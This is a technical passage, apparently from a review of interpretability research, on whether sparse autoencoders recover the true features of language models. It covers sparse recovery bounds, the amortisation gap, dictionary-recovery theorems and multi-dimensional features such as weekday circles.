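The claim therefore involves three numbers, n, k and the error, and a test has to hold two of them fixed and measure the third. If one autoencoder leaves an error of 10 percent with k = 200 and another leaves 15 percent with k = 50, we can't tell from the errors alone which network has the sparser activations. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) defines a dictionary by specifying both its size and the largest number of features it may use for one input.

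### When only one sparse code fits

Even if the directions in A are known, x = Af is a system of d equations in n unknowns, so infinitely many lists f satisfy it. Sparsity can narrow these down to one. If two different k-sparse lists f and g gave the same x, then A(f − g) would be zero, and f − g has at most 2k non-zero entries. This is impossible if every set of 2k columns of A is linearly independent. Under that condition, at most one k-sparse list fits any given x.

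Linear independence is too weak for practical use, because two sparse lists could still produce almost identical vectors, and a little noise would make them indistinguishable. The restricted isometry property rules this out. It requires that A roughly preserve the length of every sparse list. In symbols, A has the property of order s with constant δ if

(1 − δ)‖f‖² ≤ ‖Af‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖f‖² for every s-sparse f

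This means any s columns behave almost as if they were perpendicular. The useful order is s = 2k, because the property then applies to the difference between any two k-sparse lists and so keeps their activation vectors apart.

The property also makes recovery computationally feasible. A method known as basis pursuit considers all lists that reproduce x and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which avoids a search through sets of columns. Kutyniok gives the standard guarantee. If δ is below √2 − 1 (about 0.41) at order 2k, the recovered list f̂ satisfies

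‖f − f̂‖ ≤ C · σₖ(f)₁ / √k

where C depends only on δ, and σₖ(f)₁ is the best k-term error measured as a sum of absolute values. If f is exactly k-sparse, the error is zero. If f is only approximately sparse, the recovery error grows in proportion to what the best k terms miss. Candes and colleagues proved a similar bound for noisy measurements, which adds a term proportional to the noise. Approximate sparsity is therefore enough for approximate recovery.

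It is unclear whether the feature directions in a language model satisfy the condition. Computing δ for a matrix is intractable in general, and for most models the true directions are unknown. A single pair of similar directions is enough to void the guarantee. If two columns have a cosine of 0.9, the list with +1 for one feature and −1 for the other loses 90 percent of its squared length, so δ is at least 0.9. Features with related meanings could easily have directions this close. The theorem would then no longer guarantee recovery, though recovery might still work on most tokens.

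Researchers can check a sufficient condition for recovery using pairwise overlaps, but it is restrictive. If μ is the largest cosine between any two columns, recovery is guaranteed when k is below (1 + 1/μ)/2. When n is much larger than d, however, μ cannot be smaller than about 1/√d. At d = 4,096, the guarantee therefore covers at most 32 active features, even with the best possible arrangement of directions.

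### How many dimensions recovery needs

Random directions do far better than this worst-case reasoning about pairs suggests. With high probability they satisfy the restricted isometry property when

d ≥ C · k · ln(n/k)

for some constant C. The number of dimensions grows almost in proportion to the number of active features, but only logarithmically with the size of the dictionary.

Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues (2011), in *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery*, proved that this is the best possible rate for a method that must approximate every list nearly as well as its best k terms do. Their simpler proof starts with a large collection of k-sparse lists that all differ in many positions, and surrounds each with a small ball of perturbed versions. The images of these balls in d dimensions must not overlap, because an overlap would force the method to give one answer for two very different lists.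 The images must also fit inside the image of one slightly larger ball. Comparing volumes shows that at most C^d of them fit, for some constant C, while the collection has about (n/k)^(ck) lists, for some constant c. Taking logarithms gives the bound. The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) point out that extra computing power does not help, because the limit comes from the information in the measurements.

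The logarithmic factor is needed for robust recovery. For exactly sparse lists and noiseless measurements, 2k dimensions can suffice, but the matrices that achieve this become very sensitive to small errors as n grows.

For k = 100 and n = ten million, n/k is 100,000, its natural logarithm is 11.5, and the formula gives d ≥ 1,150 × C. The theory does not give a precise value of C for a real network. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimated it on synthetic data with random directions and 50 to 200 features, of which three to ten were active. Recovery with the true dictionary became nearly perfect at around C = 2. If that value carries over to much larger dictionaries, 100 active features out of ten million would need about 2,300 dimensions, well below the 4,096 of a typical language model. Increasing the total to 100 million features, with 100 still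 active, would require only about 460 more dimensions.

### Features that a linear probe can read

The network may be unable to use a sparse code that an optimisation method can recover. The next layer takes weighted sums of the entries of x and applies a nonlinear function to each, so it can read a feature in one step only if some weighted sum, called a linear probe, tracks that feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) therefore separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that features add up as directions, and linear accessibility means that linear probes can read them.

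Accessibility requires many more dimensions. If the probe for feature i is a vector bᵢ and the direction of feature j is aⱼ, then bᵢ·aⱼ is the interference from feature j in the reading of feature i. With k features active, up to k such terms can add up. Their total stays below ε if each term is below ε/k, which random directions achieve when d is of order k² ln n.

Garg and colleagues also proved that almost this many dimensions are necessary. The table of all the products bᵢ·aⱼ has rank at most d, and a low-rank table with ones on its diagonal must have some large entries elsewhere. By applying this fact to many subsets of features, they showed that when d is too small, some probe receives strong interference from at least 2k features. At least k of these push in the same direction, and together they produce a wrong reading. For on-off features and k below √n, the required number of dimensions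 is at least of order

(k² / ln k) · ln(n/k)

The bound still holds if each probe adds an offset and then applies an increasing function such as ReLU. It therefore covers the ReLU encoder of a sparse autoencoder, but not a TopK encoder, which compares latents with one another.

The following table gives figures for ten million features. The true constants are unknown, so the figures show how the requirements scale and are not predictions.

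| Active features, k | Any decoder, C = 1 | Any decoder, C = 2 | Linear probes, constant of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 140 | 280 | 600 |
| 50 | 610 | 1,220 | 7,800 |
| 100 | 1,150 | 2,300 | 25,000 |
| 200 | 2,160 | 4,330 | 82,000 |

Barin-Pacela and colleagues made the same comparison for a million features with 100 active and got 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery. They concluded that 4,096 dimensions are comfortably enough for the first but far too few for the second.

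This conclusion is too strong for typical inputs, because the linear bound requires correct readings for every combination of k features. Interference from 100 randomly chosen features partly cancels out. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions and 100 active features of strength 1, the interference in each reading has a standard deviation of about √(100/4,096), or 0.16. With a detection threshold of 0.8, the ten million probes would find about 90 of the 100 active features and give only one or two false positives. Linear reading would do worse on weak features, and on tokens where many features with similar directions are active together. So 4,096 dimensions may be enough for a network to use most of its features most of the time, but not to read every combination reliably.

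### What a one-pass encoder misses

Basis pursuit and similar methods solve a new optimisation problem for each activation vector. A sparse autoencoder instead learns one encoder and applies it to every vector in a single pass, which takes much less computation. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because the computation used in training is spread over all later uses. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's code and the best sparse code for the same vector.

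A small example shows why the gap exists. Suppose three features have directions u₁, u₂ and u₃ in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Suppose also that strengths are never negative and that at most two features are active at once. Every point in the plane then has exactly one valid code. If feature 1 has strength 1 and feature 2 has strength 0.3, the correct code is (1, 0.3, 0).

An encoder that measures how far x extends along each direction and then applies ReLU misses the weaker feature. Directions 120 degrees apart have a cosine of −0.5, so each active feature lowers the readings of the other two by half its strength. The three readings are 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and −0.65, which ReLU turns into the code (0.85, 0, 0). An iterative method would subtract 0.85u₁ from x, leaving a remainder with a positive component along u₂, and would then activate feature 2.

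Better weights can't solve the problem. To report feature 1 correctly alongside either of the others, the encoder needs a vector w with w·u₁ = 1, w·u₂ = 0 and w·u₃ = 0. These products sum to 1, but they must sum to 0 because u₁ + u₂ + u₃ = 0. O'Neill and Klindt proved the general case for any n above d and any k of at least 2. Correct codes for single features and for pairs would require n independent outputs, but before ReLU the encoder's output is a linear function of only d numbers, so at most d outputs can be independent.

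The theorem establishes that the gap exists but not how large it is. In synthetic tests with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three active at a time, O'Neill and Klindt found that iterative sparse coding produced feature strengths that correlated over 10 percent better with the true strengths than the autoencoder's did. On GPT-2 small, they compared a standard encoder with one that had an extra hidden layer, both with 16,896 latents and about 40 active per token. The reconstruction error was 6.2 percent with the standard encoder and 5.1 percent with the extra layer. Each model also learned its own dictionary, so the encoder may not account for the whole difference.

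#### Wrong codes from wrong dictionaries

An autoencoder has to learn the directions as well as infer the code, and errors in the directions may matter more. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the two separately on synthetic data by keeping a trained autoencoder's dictionary but replacing its encoder with an iterative method. This hardly improved the codes for most designs, but the same method recovered the strengths almost perfectly when given the true dictionary. In the main text, they therefore attribute the errors to the dictionary, but in an appendix they attribute the gap that persists when there are plenty of dimensions to the encoder. The replacement experiment is the more direct test, and it supports the dictionary explanation.

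Their results also show that a code can have the right number of active latents but the wrong ones. With 5,000 features and ten active at a time, a TopK autoencoder activated about the right number of latents, but only 3 percent of them were correct. This was a hard test because the training set had 5,000 examples, so each feature was active in only about ten of them. With 100 features, TopK learned 90 percent of the directions closely. The failure at larger sizes may come from too little data rather than from a limit of autoencoders. The experiments with more training data used only 100 features, so they did not test this.

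New combinations of familiar features cause a different kind of error. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a three-feature example in which inputs combined features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3, but never 1 and 3. An encoder with an extra layer recovered the feature strengths almost perfectly on these pairs. When features 1 and 3 appeared together, the encoder represented the input as one of the training pairs instead. A similar error in a language model would affect rare features most, because most of their possible combinations with other features never occur in the training data.

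#### The unknown number of active features

Iterative methods also run on real language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues classified texts using codes for Gemma 2 2B activations, with 16,384 latents. Codes from iterative dictionary learning gave an average accuracy of 95.8 percent, compared with 94.6 percent for codes from a TopK autoencoder and 95.6 percent for the raw activation vectors. These scores measure how useful the codes are for classification, but they cannot be used to check whether the codes are correct, because nobody knows how many features real activations contain or how many are active at once.

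The recovery conditions depend on how many features a typical token activates, which is unknown. An autoencoder's L0 does not measure this number, because the designer sets L0 directly or through a penalty. With ten million features, 4,096 dimensions and C = 2, random directions would allow recovery of up to about 190 active features. If a typical token activated 1,000 features of similar strength, recovery would need about 18,000 dimensions.

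## The view that activations combine a few features from a very large set

The first of the four views is that an autoencoder's codes are sparse because the network's activations are sparse, and that most latents fire rarely because most of the network's features are rare. Supporters can explain why training would produce such a network, and they point to signs that the network represents far more features than anyone has found. In October 2026, Peng and colleagues added a theory of which features an autoencoder of each size should recover.

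### Why rare features can share dimensions

Part of the explanation is that many properties rarely occur in the data. Most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King, and most positions in a photograph don't contain a dog's head. A network could usefully represent far more such properties than any layer has dimensions, so it has to leave most of them out or have them share dimensions. Elhage and colleagues built their toy model to study this tradeoff.

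The model receives a list f of feature strengths, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise random between 0 and 1. It compresses the list into a shorter vector and then tries to read the strengths back:

x = Wf

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Column wᵢ of W is the direction for feature i. Its length ends up near 1 if the model represents the feature and near 0 if it doesn't. Training minimises the squared error on each feature, weighted by the feature's importance Iᵢ.

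Without the ReLU, the loss would behave like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The first sum falls as the model represents more features, while the second measures interference and grows with any overlap between directions. In this linear model, representing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the total, however sparse the features are.

The ReLU reduces interference between features when they are sparse. When S is close to 1, most inputs have at most one active feature. If only feature i is active, at strength 1, the reading for feature j is ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ). This is zero if the overlap is negative, or if it is positive but too small to outweigh a negative offset bⱼ. An offset of −0.1, for example, removes all interference from overlaps of up to 0.1, although it also lowers correct readings by 0.1. Overlap then causes most of its error on the uncommon inputs where several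 features are active together.

The earlier example of two on-off features in one dimension also shows when sharing pays. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, and their importances are 1 and I, with I at most 1. Dropping the second feature costs I·p(1 − p), the feature's weighted variance, while storing the two as opposite directions costs (1 + I)p². Sharing is better when

p < I/(1 + 2I)

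Sharing a dimension between two equally important features is useful if each occurs on fewer than one input in three. If the second feature is only a hundredth as important as the first, each must occur on fewer than about 1 percent of inputs. In the models Elhage and colleagues trained, the switch from dropping a feature to sharing a dimension was abrupt.

*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) defines a measure of interference that accounts for co-occurrence. For on-off features with unit-length directions, it equals the cosine between two directions multiplied by the probability that both features are active. Two features that never occur together have zero effective interference, whatever the angle between them. Two independent features that each occur once in 10,000 tokens occur together only once in 100 million. The measure doesn't count false readings, in which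 an active feature triggers the reading for an inactive one, so a threshold still has to remove those.

Total interference can still be high when each pair of features rarely occurs together, because interference adds up over all the features active on a token, however rare each one is.

### Signs of superposition in trained networks

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied how superposition affects the way language models improve with size. They trained a similar toy model and varied how many features it represented. When it represented only the most frequent features, how its loss fell with size depended on the distribution of feature frequencies. When it represented all of them with overlapping directions, the loss fell in proportion to 1/d, where d is the model's width, because the squared overlaps between directions shrink at that rate. Four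 families of open language models matched the second pattern.

That is good evidence for superposition but little evidence about sparsity. In the toy model, the 1/d law held for a wide range of frequency distributions, and the average number of active features did not affect it. A language model that follows the law could therefore have few or many active features per token.

The explanation also implies that networks trained on dense inputs should show little superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) developed a measure that can test this in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They train a sparse autoencoder and compute each latent's share of the total activation. They then use the entropy H of these shares to calculate an effective number of features, e^H, and divide it by the number of neurons. In toy models, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the ground truth.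 In networks trained on algorithmic tasks, it was at most about one feature per neuron, which they think is probably because the inputs were not sparse. The result fits the explanation, but the measure relies on an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty, so using it already assumes that a sparse description is appropriate.

### Features too rare to find

If features can share neurons with little interference, a network could represent many more features than autoencoders have found. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, argued this in July 2024, after the company had extracted about 13 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, which suggests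 at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer in the data. Claude could answer questions about Olah himself too, though the team was far from finding a feature for him. Features for memorised passages could be rarer still.

Olah compared these features to dark matter, in the broad sense of matter that astronomers can't observe directly. They may be the vast majority of all features, and those below some frequency may be effectively impossible to find without a much more efficient method. A hundredfold increase would bring the number of features to over a billion.

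The limited number of dimensions does not obviously rule out this view. By the sparse recovery formula with C = 2, random directions in about 3,200 dimensions would be enough for a billion features with 100 active at once.

The argument is weak where it infers that Claude has a separate feature for each thing it knows. As with the London boroughs, Claude may represent a coffee shop through a combination of more general features. Memorised passages are better candidates for dedicated features, since a specific string of words can't obviously be built from more general parts, but Olah offered them only as a possibility.

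Olah also described the missing features as less important because they are uncommon. That is true of each one, but their combined importance depends on the frequency exponent a. The following table shows how many active features per token, on average, a dictionary of only the most common features would miss. It assumes a billion features, an average of 100 active per token, and frequencies that fall with rank i as i^(−a), capped at once per token. The larger dictionary size is the number of live latents in the largest Claude autoencoder.

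| Exponent a | Missed by the top 131,072 | Missed by the top 11.7 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 44 | 22 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 3.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

If a = 1.5, the missing features contribute little to the average activation vector. If a = 1, which is close to the estimates from latents and from concept frequencies, the largest Claude dictionary would miss about a fifth of the active features on a typical token.

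### Why a smaller exact dictionary needs twice as many active entries

Even if a network adds up features in this way, an autoencoder might describe the same vectors just as well with a different dictionary. The first theorem of Peng and colleagues limits the alternatives. They assume that the network has M features, that at most K are active on any input, with non-negative strengths, and that each activation vector is exactly the sum of the active features. They also assume the lower half of the restricted isometry property, which keeps different sparse combinations distinguishable. Under this property, there is a constant γ > 0 such that any combination of up to 2K of the unit-length feature directions, with weights v, has length at least γ‖v‖.

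The theorem also needs a rich set of inputs. Every set of K features has to occur together somewhere, with strengths varied enough to fill the K-dimensional space that their directions span. Suppose a rival dictionary that meets the same distinguishability condition describes every activation vector exactly. Then:

- it cannot have fewer than K active entries per input at most;
- if it has M entries and at most K active, it is the network's own dictionary in a different order;
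- if it has fewer than M entries, some input needs at least 2K of them.

The proof begins with one set of K features, whose combinations fill a K-dimensional space. The rival dictionary has only finitely many sets of entries that could describe those combinations. Finitely many lower-dimensional spaces can't cover a K-dimensional one, so a single set of rival entries must span the whole space, which requires at least K entries. If the two dictionaries have the same size and the same K, their sets match one to one. Two sets that share only feature i intersect only along its direction. The matching sets in the rival dictionary must intersect along the same line, so the rival dictionary contains that direction too.

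The proof for a smaller rival links each feature to the rival entries needed to write its direction. It assumes, for contradiction, that at most 2K − 1 entries are ever active together. Any K features can occur together, so between them they link to at most 2K − 1 entries. If the rival has fewer entries than there are features, some features have to share entries, and Peng and colleagues show that some 2K + 1 features are then connected in a tree by 2K shared entries. The features in a tree can be divided into two groups so that every connection runs between the groups. The smaller group has at most K features but links to all 2K entries, which contradicts the limit.

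A smaller dictionary usually costs much more than a doubling. For almost every choice of feature directions, Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary with M′ entries, where M′ is above d, needs at least

1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M

active entries on some input. At d = 4,096, making the dictionary 10 percent smaller requires at least 411 active entries, even if the network itself never uses more than 100. The proof counts adjustable numbers. M unit directions have M(d − 1) of them, and a smaller dictionary can make up the shortfall only by using more entries per feature.

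These results would mean that the network's features are more than one convenient description among many. But the results apply only if the assumptions hold, and they don't prove the assumptions. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a sceptic could treat such a strong conclusion as evidence against the assumptions.

### When an autoencoder recovers a feature

Real autoencoders may have far fewer latents than the network has features, and they reconstruct vectors only approximately. The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the fraction of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(n) be the sum of these frequencies over all features beyond the n most common. T(n) is also the average number of active features that a dictionary of the n most common ones would miss, as in the table above. An autoencoder with n latents recovers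 feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(n)

where C does not depend on n or M. Recovery means that some latent has nearly the same direction as the feature and, with a suitable threshold, fires on nearly the same inputs. The autoencoder has to use k = K, and its error must be within a constant factor of the best possible for its size. Exactly K features must be active on every input, with strengths that vary over the whole range from 0 to 1. Each feature must also appear without any given other feature on at least some fixed share of its inputs.

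The argument has four steps:

1. A dictionary of the n most common features would have an average squared error of at most K · T(n), so a nearly optimal autoencoder can't do much worse.
2. If feature i is common compared with that error, the autoencoder must reconstruct most inputs containing i well. Otherwise those inputs alone would push the error above the bound.
3. When the autoencoder reconstructs the vectors for one set of K features well, some set of K latents must span almost the same space. It might seem that the autoencoder could cover that space with many sets of latents, each used in a small region. But nearby vectors have similar codes, so there is a region large enough to determine the space in which a single set of latents is always active.
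4. Feature i is the only feature that all the well-reconstructed sets containing i have in common, because every other feature is sometimes absent. The matching sets of latents then also have exactly one latent in common, and its direction is close to that of feature i.

The guarantee is weak in practice. If pᵢ is proportional to i^(−a) with a above 1 and M is very large, the number of features covered grows as n^(1 − 1/a). For a = 1.5 and n = 131,072, the number covered is an unknown constant times the cube root of 131,072, which is about 51. Making the autoencoder a thousand times wider would raise the number only tenfold.

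The published proof also requires a constant C above 1,000, even for K = 2, and with that value the condition would not cover any feature at this width. The theorem is least informative at a = 1, where the missing features matter most, because T(131,072) is 44 in the table and no frequency can exceed 1.

In simulations by Peng and colleagues, autoencoders recovered a much larger share of the features. They generated vectors in 512 dimensions from 4,096 random directions, with eight active at a time, and trained TopK autoencoders with between 128 and 4,096 latents. With a = 1.6 and k = 8, about 94 to 96 percent of the latents at each width had a counterpart with a similar activation pattern in every wider autoencoder. For 2,048 latents, the theorem's n^(1 − 1/a) is only about 17. They suggest that the theorem falls short of the simulation results because it covers any dictionary with a low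 enough error and does not use the structure of the best ones.

The simulated task is probably easier than the real one. With C = 2 in the sparse recovery formula, recovering eight active features out of 4,096 requires about 100 dimensions, a fifth of those available in the simulation. A language model with 100 active features out of ten million would need more than half of its 4,096 dimensions.

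### Broad features and their special cases

The recovery principle excludes the common case where one feature is always active when another is. For example, a token about jazz is also about music, so the "jazz" feature is never active without the "music" feature. Peng and colleagues prove a separate version for families of one parent feature and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. An autoencoder with n latents recovers all three features in a family if the parent's frequency is at least a constant times the total frequency of all families beyond the n/3 most common.

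This version guarantees only that latents fire on the right inputs and leaves their directions partly open. If the parent has strength s and direction a, and the child has strength t and direction c, then for any number λ

s·a + t·c = (s + λt)·a + t·(c − λa)

Both sides give the same vector and have two active entries, which fire on the same inputs as before. But the child's direction differs between the two sides.

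The theory may also explain why parent latents disappear in mid-sized dictionaries. Suppose a network represents a cat as "pet" plus "cat" and a dog as "pet" plus "dog", always at equal strengths. An autoencoder with one latent available for these features learns a mixture that fires on both animals. With two latents, it learns "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", so no latent fires on pets in general. With three, it can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately. Parent latents should therefore disappear as dictionaries grow and return when they grow further.

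The return requires a large enough k. In this example, the two-latent dictionary reconstructs each animal perfectly with one active latent, while the three-latent dictionary needs two. A strict limit on active latents thus favours the mixtures, even when the dictionary has room for all three features. The strengths of parent and child never vary separately, so the inputs are not rich enough for the first theorem to rule this out.

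### How far the assumptions hold

Exact sparsity is the least realistic assumption. The proof of the recovery principle guarantees recovery of feature i only if the average squared error is below a small constant times pᵢ, the feature's frequency. With strengths of at most 1, a feature that occurs once in a million tokens would need an error below one millionth. Autoencoders for GPT-2 small left 5 or 6 percent of the variance unexplained. If every activation vector contains many weak features or a dense component, some error will remain at any width, and the theorem will never cover features below a certain frequency. The simulations did not test this, because every input had exactly eight active features.

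Text also falls far short of the richness condition, because almost none of the possible sets of 100 features out of ten million would occur in any text. The recovery principle requires only that any two features sometimes appear apart, but near-synonyms and features with a fixed parent come close to violating even this weaker condition.

Correlated features also complicate the explanation of why networks would be sparse. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that in real data, including text, a few principal components often capture most of the covariance between features. A network can then arrange the directions of correlated features so that their overlap strengthens correct readings. "Snow" and "winter" could have similar directions, because the presence of one is evidence for the other. A network may therefore represent more features than it has dimensions because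 the features are correlated, as well as because they are rare.

The view can still hold when some features have similar directions. Garg and colleagues show that linear probes can perfectly read two features whose directions overlap strongly, as long as each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. Peng and colleagues require only that γ be above zero. If two directions have a cosine of 0.9, γ can be at most 0.32, which is allowed but makes the constant C much larger.

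The right value of k is unknown for any language model, and a wrong value can make an autoencoder learn mixtures of features instead of the features themselves. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes tests on synthetic data with an average of 11 active features. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. One with an L0 of 5 mixed correlated features in every latent, while one with an L0 of 18 learned some mixtures but still had many correct latents. In a smaller example, lowering L0 from the true value of 2 to 1.8 caused mixing. These results suggest that setting k too high is safer than setting it too low.

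Peng and colleagues suspect that L0 was too low in the autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, because latents for related places, such as the Golden Gate Bridge and Alcatraz, have similar directions. They interpret these latents as mixtures that share a feature for San Francisco. If so, some tokens activate more features than the autoencoders' average of under 300 latents. But the network itself might represent related places with similar directions, because they tend to occur together.

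### What should happen as dictionaries grow

If the view is right, a wider autoencoder should keep the latents of a narrower one and add latents for rarer features, giving the distribution of firing rates a longer tail. K-means clusters, by contrast, all tend to get smaller as their number grows. Autoencoders trained on different texts should also share latents for features that occur in both. In experiments on two text-embedding models, Peng and colleagues found many latents shared across autoencoder sizes and across datasets.

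If a dictionary grows while k stays fixed, its old latents must lose some activations to the new ones, because the firing rates sum to k. In the first row of the table, a dictionary of the 131,072 most common features contains 56 of the 100 features active on a typical token. A TopK autoencoder with k = 100 still activates 100 latents, so about 44 of them substitute for features that the dictionary lacks. As the dictionary grows, new latents for those features should replace these substitutes. The old latents should keep their directions and still fire on inputs that contain their own features.

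## The view that features are multi-dimensional and large autoencoders divide them

The second of the four views is that many features are manifolds, and that many latents in a large dictionary each represent a small piece of one. Suppose a network represents the day of the week as a position on a circle. An autoencoder could divide the circle into seven arcs or twenty, with one latent for each arc. Each latent would fire less often with twenty arcs, although the feature is the same.

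On this view, an activation vector is still a sum of a few features from a large set. But each active feature adds a point on its own curve or surface, which occupies only a few of the d dimensions, rather than a fixed direction multiplied by a strength.

### Weekdays and months on circles

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes multi-dimensional features from collections of one-dimensional ones. It defines a feature as irreducible if no rotation splits it into two parts that vary independently or two parts that never occur together. The latitude and longitude of a place might split into independent parts, while dog breeds with one direction each would split into parts that never occur together. A circle splits in neither way, because its two coordinates constrain each other and are both non-zero at almost every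 point.

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" looks for irreducible features by grouping latents with similar directions, reconstructing activation vectors from one group at a time, and examining the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. Weekdays and months did the same in Mistral 7B. Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents scored for irreducibility, the weekday, month and year groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

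They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. At the token naming the day or month, they moved the vector's position on the circle to a different day or month and set the rest of the vector to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. They also tested points at other angles and distances from the centre in Mistral 7B and found that the angle encodes the day. GPT-2 has the circle too but solved only 8 of 49 weekday problems, so finding a circle doesn't establish that a model computes with it.

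In Mistral 7B, phrases placing an event very early or very late on a given day shifted the representation's position toward the previous or next day, as expected if the model represents time continuously. Seven separate points alone would not show this, because they could also be seven ordinary features with related directions.

Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples. They could not tell whether such features are uncommon or have too many dimensions to recognise in a plot, or whether their grouping method missed them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) added several from Llama 3.1 8B, including ages, temperatures and colours. Moving activations gradually from one value to another changed the model's predictions smoothly. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found these examples with prompts written to vary one chosen quantity,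 so the examples cannot be used to estimate what share of all features are manifolds.

### How latents tile a circle

Four latents are enough to reconstruct every point on a circle exactly. Two perpendicular directions span the plane, and each needs two latents pointing in opposite directions because activations can't be negative. Two of the four latents are active at almost every point.

If the autoencoder can spare only one active latent for the circle, it does better by tiling, which means giving each latent its own arc. With m evenly spaced latents, the average squared error as a share of the squared radius is

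½ − sin(2π/m) / (4π/m)

which is close to 3.3/m² when m is large. The following table assumes that weekdays occur on one token in 1,000 and are spread evenly around the circle.

| Latents on the circle | Arc per latent | Error | Firing rate of each latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 18% | 1 token in 4,000 |
| 7 | 51° | 6.4% | 1 in 7,000 |
| 24 | 15° | 0.6% | 1 in 24,000 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 0.03% | 1 in 100,000 |

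All four rows describe a single feature. The latents in the last row are 25 times rarer than those in the first, but they don't represent a new feature.

An L1 penalty also favors tiling, though less strongly. A point halfway between two perpendicular directions needs an activation of 0.71 on each, a total of 1.41, while a latent pointing at it needs only 1. Averaged over the circle, the total for the four-latent solution is 1.27, so tiling can reduce the penalty by at most about a fifth. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained ReLU autoencoders on such a circle. Adding latents lowered the loss slightly, and the improvement continued until the autoencoders were using dozens of latents for the circle.

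### Where an autoencoder puts its latents

Latents that tile one feature are unavailable for others. To work out the best allocation, Michaud and colleagues adapted a model that Ari Brill had developed for the scaling of neural networks. They assume that each latent serves a single feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The average loss is then a sum with one term per feature:

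p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …, where n₁ + n₂ + … = N

Here N is the size of the dictionary, pᵢ is the frequency of feature i, nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to it, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains when the feature occurs.

If every feature is a single direction, the first latent assigned to a feature removes most of the loss from that feature, and a second latent removes none. The best allocation is then one latent for each of the N most common features, which is consistent with the first view.

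With manifolds, further latents keep helping. Suppose the loss on each feature falls as nᵢ^(−β) and the frequency of the i-th feature is proportional to i^(−a). Michaud and colleagues write a as 1 + α. One more latent for feature i lowers the total loss by about

β · pᵢ · nᵢ^(−β−1)

At the best allocation this gain is the same for every feature, because otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would lower the loss. Solving for nᵢ gives

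nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−γ), where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

Let M be the rank of the rarest feature that gets a latent. Then n_M is about 1, every other nᵢ is (M/i)^γ, and the total is

N = M^γ · (1 + 2^(−γ) + 3^(−γ) + … + M^(−γ))

When β is larger than α, γ is below 1 and the sum in brackets grows roughly as M^(1−γ)/(1 − γ). Multiplying by M^γ gives N ≈ M/(1 − γ), so the number of features found grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. When β is smaller than α, γ is above 1 and the sum approaches a constant. N then grows as M^γ, and therefore

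M ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

In this regime, the share of latents that find a new feature approaches zero.

For example, a = 1.5 and β = 0.25 give α = 0.5 and γ = 1.2. The number of features found grows as N^0.83, and M/N falls by about a third with every tenfold increase in width. Solving the sum numerically gives these values:

| Latents | Features found | Share of latents finding a new feature | Latents on the most common feature |
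|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 26,000 | 2.6% | 200,000 |
| 10 million | 174,000 | 1.7% | 1.9 million |
| 100 million | 1.16 million | 1.2% | 19 million |

If β were 1 instead, the number of features found would be about a quarter of the number of latents at every width.

A single manifold can cause the same problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with a = 1.5 in which only the most common feature was a manifold and all others were single directions. An autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. A β of about 0.05 produces this split under the marginal-gain rule. The manifold would then take up about 80 percent of the latents in a dictionary of 100,000 and 97 percent in one of 100 million.

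### Evidence on the two regimes

Michaud and colleagues leave open which regime real autoencoders are in, and two obvious measurements can't settle it. The first is the loss curve, which in the model follows a smooth power law in both regimes, because loss falls as N^(−α) or N^(−β), whichever exponent is smaller.

The second is how frequent a concept must be to get a latent. In the model, this threshold falls as N^(−(1+α)) when the number of learned features grows in proportion to width, and as N^(−(1+β)) when it grows more slowly. Templeton and colleagues found that the threshold fell roughly as 1/N for Claude 3 Sonnet. That result fits single-direction features if a is close to 1, but it fits a steeper frequency distribution equally well if common manifolds have a β close to zero.

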